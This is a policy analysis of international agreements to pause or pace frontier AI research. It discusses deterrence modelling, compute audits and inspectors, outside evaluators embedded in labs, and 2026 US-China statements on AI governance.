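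A more dangerous race could make an agreement harder to keep. The game assumes a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but Gan's simulation gives 80 per cent. With the higher figure, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, so its threat to restart would not be credible. The agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research had made a race less deadly. The benefit of pausing also depends on whether the first country to build the most advanced AI can end the danger from the other's programme. A 24-month pause leaves a 7 per cent risk of catastrophe if it can and a 79 per cent risk if it cannot.

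Even successful deterrence might not reassure a nervous government. Under Gan's minimum monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would not be caught in time in 68 per cent of cases. Cutting that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would cost about 5.2 by his formula, more than three times what either country gains.

### Making the work visible

A laboratory could begin by declaring its staff and projects. Inspectors could then interview researchers and check their answers against the computers they used. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for many kinds of claim. But a declaration can be true and still leave something out. Biopreparat did real medical work, which served as cover for the Soviet biological weapons programme.

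Auditing computers gives firmer evidence. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each data centre keep a record of what its chips do, and that inspectors repeat some of the recorded jobs on computers both sides trust. The centre would then have to show that its unexplained chip-hours were too few for a banned run. They also suggest arranging chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. Such groups could still run models that answer users' questions, but would be poor at training a large model together.

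How much work inspectors must check depends on the size of run they want to rule out. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the cap in MIRI's draft agreement, takes about 280,000 hours on one H100 chip. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips provides 72 million chip-hours in 30 days, so inspectors would have to account for all but 0.4 per cent of those hours to rule out one such run. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations takes about 140 million chip-hours. If inspectors had checked 90 per cent of the work, a cheat using the other 10 per cent would need about 19 months to finish a run of that size. Audits are much better at ruling out very large runs than small ones, and better training methods would let a company do more with small runs. Most of the techniques that Scher and Thiergart describe require years of development, though visits by inspectors could replace some of them.

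Publishing research would reveal more of what audits miss. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports the idea because outsiders could learn which research was frightening and stop it. But openness also helps a follower copy the leader. In Gan's model, it would make monitoring cheaper and catch-up faster, and he does not estimate which effect would be larger.

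Amodei's first step towards pacing is to place outside evaluators inside each AI company, with access similar to an employee's. They would check training as well as finished models, and report incidents. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised in September 2026 that his company would do the same. On 15 October, CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had started work at Anthropic. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined information, but METR can object publicly.

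These terms are fairly generous for a company safety check, but they would not satisfy a foreign government that wanted to know whether research had stopped. Anthropic does not normally let the evaluators see its models' architecture, which might contain an important improvement. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears leaks because evaluators may also work for competitors. Anthropic also chose the evaluators itself. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit such a laboratory. A Chinese government would probably want its own inspectors there, and the United States would want its own in Chinese laboratories.

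More visibility could also make laboratories easier to attack. Barnett and Scher consider a world in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. That world would be stable only if each country could see its rivals' progress and interfere with it. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war there as high.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

American companies have discussed slowing down more openly than either government. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes a policy expert who had talked to many signatories and said they wanted to be able to slow down later, not a pause.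 According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for laws that would include speed limits on AI's ability to improve itself. Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety but keep its own export controls.

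Those controls had already caused trouble in talks between the two governments. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland at which Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an academic worry and soon turned to chip exports. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, says Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal for limits as "a trap". The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

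After President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said they had agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. In Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, a Chinese spokesman said that the dialogue rested on respect, fairness and reciprocity, and that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI.

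On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) adds that he expected Trump and Xi to advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen around a summit on 18 and 19 November. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

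None of these statements commits either country to limit training or research. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the September agreement may be close to the most that current relations allow. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Scher and colleagues acknowledge in the July 2026 version of their draft that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist.

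### How each arrangement looks to leader and follower

The tests of speed, symmetry and visibility apply to AI laboratories as well as nuclear ones, but AI laboratories that kept their chips could restart in weeks rather than years. How long a cheating country stayed ahead would then depend mostly on how long other countries took to notice.

| Arrangement | Speed of restart | Symmetry | Visibility | Who would prefer it |
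|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any research below a cap on training | Weeks | Favours the country with better researchers and more chips | Inspectors can count chips, but new methods stay hidden | Leader |
| Safety research only, on audited chips | Weeks or months | Keeps the gap about the same at first | Depends on judging each project | Leader, if it trusts the audits |
| Open research on audited chips | Weeks | Narrows the gap | Good for declared work | Follower |
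| Strict limits on research, with chips monitored | Months or longer as experts leave | Leaves the leader with its earlier lead | Good for large projects, poor for small groups | Neither clearly |
| One joint laboratory | Weeks for whoever controls it | Equal if members have equal access | Good inside, and other large projects are illegal | Follower |

A leader in AI would want to keep its laboratories because they make its threat to restart believable. It would worry most about a follower that copied its methods and had plenty of chips. It might accept inspectors in its data centres but resist publishing its research.

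A follower gets less protection from its own laboratories. In Gan's example, its own research moves at about 13 per cent of the leader's full speed when both have the same capability, and most of its progress comes from copying. If the leader advanced in secret, the follower would have little to copy and could not respond in time by restarting its own research. It would need to see inside the leader's laboratories, have the leader's research restricted, or get enough chips to compete. The first two would require the leader to give up some of its secrets or its freedom to do research. The third would conflict with the export controls that Amodei wants to keep.

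A follower that did get those chips would be better able to respond to a cheating leader, but it would also catch up faster if it were the one cheating. With as much computing power as the leader and nothing to copy, it would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months at the start of a pause, and the leader would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter it.
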